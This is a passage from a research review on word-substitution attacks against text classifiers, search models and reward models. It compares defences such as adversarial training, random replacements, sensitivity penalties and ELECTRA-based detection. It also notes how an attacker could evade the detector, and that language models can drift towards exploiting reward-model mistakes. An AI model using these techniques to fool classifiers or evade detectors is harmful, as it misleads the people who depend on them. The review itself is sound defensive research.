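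The two methods make different mistakes. BERT-Attack produced "they knows" and replaced the name of the Guardian newspaper with "forward". The language model repeated itself, as in "belief beliefs", and often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. The euphemisms are a problem in this field, where many of the original texts are crude.

These ratings favour large language models on meaning, but they are relative, so they don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept the correct label. TREPAT also changed both the search and the source of the words. None of these studies had BERT and a large language model fill the same blanks with the same filters and the same number of queries, which would be a cleaner experiment.

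TREPAT sends fewer queries to the target model, but OLMo has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT and has to generate its rephrasings token by token. The main results count queries but not computing time, so they can't show which method needs less computation overall.

None of these studies measured repeatability either. A downloaded copy of BERT should rank the same candidates in the same order every time. A large language model often samples its output, so two runs can give different rephrasings, though fixing the random seed largely prevents this. A company can also change or withdraw a model it hosts, a problem that an open model such as OLMo avoids. Testers who use a hosted model can still save the altered texts and give the same set to every target.

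## Does training on perturbed text make models more robust?

Training on altered text usually makes a model more robust, but mainly against the kind of attack that produced the text. Replacement words from a masked language model also introduce wrong labels into the training data. In the clearest comparison so far, training with these replacements lowered accuracy on ordinary text, while training with synonyms mostly did not.

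Researchers call this adversarial training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, define it as finding the model parameters θ that minimise the average of

L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

Here x is a training text and y is its label. L is the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and A(θ, x, y) is the altered text that an attack finds for the current model. The number α sets how much the altered texts count, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1. Their program works like this:

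1. Train the model on the original texts once.
2. Attack the current model on randomly chosen training texts, keeping only the successes, until there are enough altered texts to equal 20% of the original data.
3. Give each altered text its original label, add it to the original data and train on everything once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, attacking the updated model each time.

The same y appears in both terms of the formula, which is right only if the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Suppose a search turns "The service was poor" into "The service was excellent", and the program adds the new sentence to the training data as a negative review. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.02, the loss is −log 0.02, or 3.9. A correctly labelled example that narrowly fools the classifier, with a probability of 0.42 for the correct label, has a loss of 0.9. The mislabelled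 sentence therefore has a stronger effect on training.

Keeping only successful attacks adds to the problem. Asthana and colleagues found that only 31% of BAE's successful attacks on film review sentences still fit their original label. At that rate, adding altered texts equal to 20% of the original data would leave about 11.5% of the training set with wrong labels.

### Early gains against the same attack

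Li, Ma and colleagues tested adversarial training by using BERT-Attack to alter MNLI training sentences and training their target model further on the results. They then attacked the retrained model on the same test sentences as before. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. But BERT-Attack still caused errors on about 73% of the sentences the retrained model had labelled correctly, down from 91% before retraining.

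Some of the training labels were probably wrong, since annotators agreed with the original label for only 70% of BERT-Attack's MNLI texts. Others were debatable, as in one published example where the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis was that all of the rooms have them. The recorded label, "contradiction", is right for the original premise only if "some" means "not all", and whether "many" also means "not all" is a matter of judgement.

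Li, Zhang and colleagues used CLARE to alter training examples from AG News. They retrained a BERT classifier and TextCNN, a smaller and older kind of neural network, using either all of the training data or a random 10%. The table shows the results before and after adversarial training.

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on unaltered news | CLARE's success rate | Words CLARE changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
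| BERT | All | 95.0% → 94.8% | 79.1% → 61.1% | 6.1% → 11.2% |
| TextCNN | All | 91.2% → 90.7% | 92.7% → 82.4% | 5.0% → 5.8% |
| BERT | 10% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 96.1% → 83.8% | 5.4% → 13.0% |
| TextCNN | 10% | 83.6% → 85.6% | 99.0% → 95.5% | 5.6% → 5.9% |

Adding altered texts to the full training data lowered CLARE's success rate against BERT by 18.0 points, and CLARE had to change almost twice as many words. The altered texts improved ordinary accuracy only for TextCNN trained on little data, which suggests that they are most useful as extra examples when a weak model has too few.

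Both teams report figures only for the attack they used in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which other attacks were less effective than CLARE against the retrained classifier. This is weak evidence of general robustness, because CLARE was already the strongest attack in their comparison before retraining. Yoo and Qi note that most earlier studies had the same gap, and call resistance to the training attack "hardly surprising".

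### Synonyms compared with BERT's suggestions

Yoo and Qi built two versions of an attack that differ only in their source of replacement words. A2T uses the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors, and A2T-MLM uses BERT's predictions. Both rank words by gradients and apply the same checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. The table shows how often each attack fooled BERT classifiers after different kinds of training. The rates start fairly low because the similarity limits were strict.

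| Test set | Attack | No adversarial training | Trained with A2T | Trained with A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 34.5% |
| | A2T-MLM | 76.6% | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| Short film reviews | A2T | 20.9% | 13.2% | 18.9% |
| | A2T-MLM | 37.7% | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| Yelp | A2T | 25.4% | 11.5% | 21.0% |
| | A2T-MLM | 47.1% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
| SNLI | A2T | 53.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% |
| | A2T-MLM | 77.9% | 76.7% | 37.1% |

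Each kind of training helped against both attacks, but much more against the attack used to create its training examples. On SNLI, training with synonyms gave almost no protection against BERT's suggestions.

Part of the benefit may come simply from training on more varied text. When Yoo and Qi instead added texts they had translated into German and back, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell to 33.1%, slightly lower than after training with A2T-MLM. But on the other test sets, translation gave much less protection against A2T-MLM than training with that attack did.

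Yoo and Qi also ran four published attacks against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Training with either version lowered the attacks' success rate in all but five of 64 comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points. In one of the exceptions, training a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success rate against it from 55.9% to 67.7%.

Against BAE, which also uses BERT's predictions, A2T-MLM was the better training method in seven of eight cases. Against the other three attacks, the better method depended on the classifier. A2T did better in 10 of 12 cases for BERT classifiers, as one would expect because these attacks take their words from synonym lists or word vectors. But A2T-MLM did better in 10 of 12 cases for RoBERTa classifiers, so the match between training and attack evidently isn't the only thing that matters.

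The effect on ordinary accuracy is clearer. Training with A2T-MLM lowered it in all eight combinations of model and test set, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Training with A2T raised it slightly in six and lowered it slightly in the two on SNLI. A2T-MLM also usually lowered accuracy on text of a different kind from the training data. For example, a BERT classifier trained on short film reviews got 90.6% of Yelp reviews right without adversarial training and 85.3% after training with A2T-MLM.

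Yoo and Qi attribute these losses to replacements that change the meaning, producing false adversarial examples. Ordinary accuracy fell most on SNLI, which fits this explanation because one replacement there can easily change the label.

Wrong labels can also distort the measure of robustness. Before any adversarial training, A2T fooled RoBERTa less often than BERT on every test set, but A2T-MLM fooled RoBERTa more often. Yoo and Qi suggest that when a replacement changed the correct label, RoBERTa more often gave the new label, which the program counted as an error, while BERT more often kept the old one and so appeared more robust.

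Adversarial training could have the same effect. If a model learns from mislabelled texts to keep its answer when "poor" becomes "excellent", it will score well against A2T-MLM because its answer no longer depends on a word that should change it. Some of the fall on SNLI from 77.9% to 37.1% may therefore be false robustness. Separating real from false robustness would require people to relabel the altered texts, which Yoo and Qi did not do.

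### Augmentation for named entity recognition

In named entity recognition, a changed context usually leaves the labels intact, so this task should suit adversarial training better. But when Lin and colleagues tried to improve RoBERTa-CRF, they didn't train it on contexts altered by BERT. They added training sentences made in three other ways:

- Entity switching replaces a name with one of the same type from another sentence.
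- Random masking replaces the letters of each name with random letters and keeps the capitals in place.
- Mixing up joins the first half of one sentence, up to and including a name, to the part of another sentence that follows a name of the same type.

The table gives F1 on the four versions of the test set.

| Extra training data | Original | New context | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
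| None | 92.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| Entity switching | 91.4 | 85.7 | 64.7 | 59.1 |
| Random masking | 92.6 | 86.4 | 66.3 | 60.0 |
| Mixing up | 92.0 | 86.9 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

All three methods lowered F1 on the new contexts. These results provide little evidence about adversarial training with a masked language model, because two methods changed only the names, and the third, mixing up, spliced sentences without replacing individual context words.

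Random masking helped most with new names. Lin and colleagues suggest that masking exposes the model to more patterns of names and makes the model rely more on context. The other results are at least consistent with that, since a model that relies more on context should lose more when the context changes. The new contexts lowered scores by 6.2 points with random masking and 5.2 without it, though a one-point difference could easily be chance.

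### Random replacements and averaged predictions

Attacking a whole training set is slow. Hauser and colleagues replaced the search with random substitutions. During training, their program uses gradients to find the most important words in each text, up to 40% of them, and replaces each with a word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine of more than 0.5 with the original's. It chooses a candidate v for the word w with a probability proportional to

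1 − cos(w, v)

The program favours less similar candidates because attacks tend to use them. For example, it picks a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.5 five times as often as one at 0.9.

The second step takes place when the trained model classifies a text. The program makes eight copies of the text and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, excluding stop words. It then adds up the model's raw scores for each label across the copies and chooses the label with the highest total. If an attack depends on one chosen word, the replacements may remove its effect in most copies.

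Hauser and colleagues required the attacks to meet the same limit on word similarity. The table shows the results for BERT classifiers.

| Test set | Measure | Ordinary training | Random replacements in training | With averaging as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Accuracy on unaltered text | 94.6% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| | TextFooler's success rate | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| | BERT-Attack's success rate | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
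| Yelp | Accuracy on unaltered text | 97.3% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| | TextFooler's success rate | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| | BERT-Attack's success rate | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

Attack success rates below 5% may overstate how well the defence works, for two reasons. The similarity limit had already removed most of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News before the defence was applied. More importantly, Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the model without the averaging step and added that step only when they classified the finished texts. An attacker who could query the whole system would search for words that still cause errors after the averaging. Hauser and colleagues expect this search to be difficult, partly because the output is random, but they didn't try it.

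They also compared their random replacements with real adversarial training. In the simplest version, they ran TextFooler once over the entire training set and trained a new model on the original texts and TextFooler's altered versions. On AG News this took about 45 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for random replacements, and gave similar protection. On Yelp it failed, as training on 179,335 of TextFooler's texts raised TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 95.1%.

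Hauser and colleagues suspect that the altered Yelp reviews were too mild to teach the model much because the originals were so easy to attack. On Yelp, 26% of successful attacks changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The altered reviews also exploited weaknesses in the old model, while the final test searched for new attacks on the retrained one.

Attacking the model repeatedly during training avoids that mismatch. On AG News, this reduced BERT-Attack's success rate to 9.4%, but it took 160 hours and lowered accuracy on unperturbed text to 92.8%. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues had to stop training early, and the result was worse than training with random replacements.

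### Does the protection carry over?

The 2026 work by Tamber and colleagues on search systems and reward models is a stricter test of whether protection carries over, because they used masked-model swaps only to attack the models. They trained on crude edits to characters and words, gradient-guided swaps, small changes to the word vectors, and texts with irrelevant sentences or the search query inserted.

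For most of these methods they didn't have to assume that the altered text deserved its old label. If s is the model's score, x is the original text and x′ the altered one, they added a penalty proportional to

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The penalty is zero unless the altered text scores higher than the original. It relies on a weaker assumption than an unchanged label, since a random edit can make a passage worse but will rarely make it more relevant.

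The table shows how the combination of all these methods affected attacks with masked-model swaps.

| Target | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% → 100% | 34 → 44 |
| Reranker | 93.8% → 92.4% | 88 → 116 |
| Reward model | 99.3% → 97.0% | 49 → 83 |

The models became harder to fool with an attack they had not trained on, but a long enough search still nearly always fooled them. Ordinary performance rose slightly for the retriever and reranker and fell slightly for the reward model.

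Training the reranker on crude edits alone protected it about as well as training on the full combination, raising the average number of steps to 115. Training on paraphrases had almost no effect on the retriever or reranker. Protection carried over poorly between swaps and insertions. Training the reranker on inserted text almost eliminated the errors from inserted sentences, but masked-model swaps then succeeded slightly faster than before.

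More robust reward models are useful even without attackers, because a language model trained on a reward model's scores can drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B with a robust reward model and another with an ordinary one, then had another language model compare their responses. The judge preferred the version trained with the robust reward model by 46% to 43% at one setting and by 46% to 40% at another.

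In *destroR*, a study of Bangla sentiment analysis, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) also found that classifiers still made many errors after adversarial training. They trained five models in three ways and tested them on four datasets. BAE attacks still succeeded 56.2% of the time after training on paraphrases, and 51.7% after training on texts from several kinds of attack. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Averaged over the three kinds of training, BAE's success rate was 40.2% against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

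Ahmed and colleagues do not report comparable figures for the models before adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. They also did not have people check the labels, so some of the remaining errors may have been correct answers.

### Limiting how far the output can move

Another approach avoids generating altered texts, and so avoids giving them wrong labels. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, add a penalty for sensitivity to the training loss. They calculate a table of numbers M, in which M_ij is the most that output i can change per unit of change in input j. If the inputs change by amounts δ_j, output i can move by no more than

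Σ M_ij |δ_j|

For example, if two inputs each have a limit of 0.2, changing one by 0.5 and the other by 1.0 can move the output by at most 0.3. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries in M.

On IMDB reviews, this raised a BERT-based classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 90.6%, while its accuracy without an attack stayed at 92.1%. The next best defence in the comparison reached 84.4%. For two older kinds of network, accuracy under three other attacks rose from below 3% to between 76% and 84%.

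None of these attacks used a masked language model. The words BERT proposes are often less similar to the original than synonyms are, so they can produce larger input changes and a looser limit. The formula also starts from the vectors that enter the protected layers. In the BERT-based classifier, BERT produces those vectors, so changing one word can alter the vectors for all the others. The 90.6% is therefore a test result against one attack, not a guarantee for any replacement word. Bouri and Saoud add that their method doesn't directly apply to tasks that label individual words, such as named entity recognition, or to attacks that change text length.

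A less sensitive model might also miss real changes in meaning, because words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. The unchanged accuracy on ordinary reviews suggests this did little harm, but reviews usually contain many clues to their sentiment. Sentence pairs that differ only in using "good" or "bad" would be a better test.

### Detecting replaced words

Instead of retraining the target model, a defender can try to recognise altered texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model that learned to tell which words in a text a small masked language model had replaced. BAE's edits are much the same kind of replacement, so ELECTRA needs no further training. The detector works in four steps:

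1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the target model with the original text and the masked one.
4. If the model's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the program flags the text.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a technology story, and the classifier labelled it world news. Masking the suspicious tokens restored the correct label with a confidence of 0.96.

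When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered texts, the ELECTRA detector caught about 98% of BAE's successful attacks on AG News and IMDB and 99% on Yelp. A detector based on GPT-2's perplexity caught only 18–24%. Most of BAE's texts are evidently fluent enough to pass a perplexity check, but they still contain signs of replacement that ELECTRA can find.

A 10% false alarm rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were altered, the detector would catch 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

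The published attacks in this test were also not designed to avoid detection. ELECTRA is freely available, so an attacker could use it to discard candidates it flags as suspicious, just as existing attacks discard those with low sentence similarity. Zhu and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers on English text, and other languages would need their own version of ELECTRA.

Detection can protect a deployed system from tampering, but it doesn't correct the weakness that a stress test found. If a customer writes the same unusual sentence that an attack would produce, the target model will still get it wrong, and the detector may flag an honest review as an attack.
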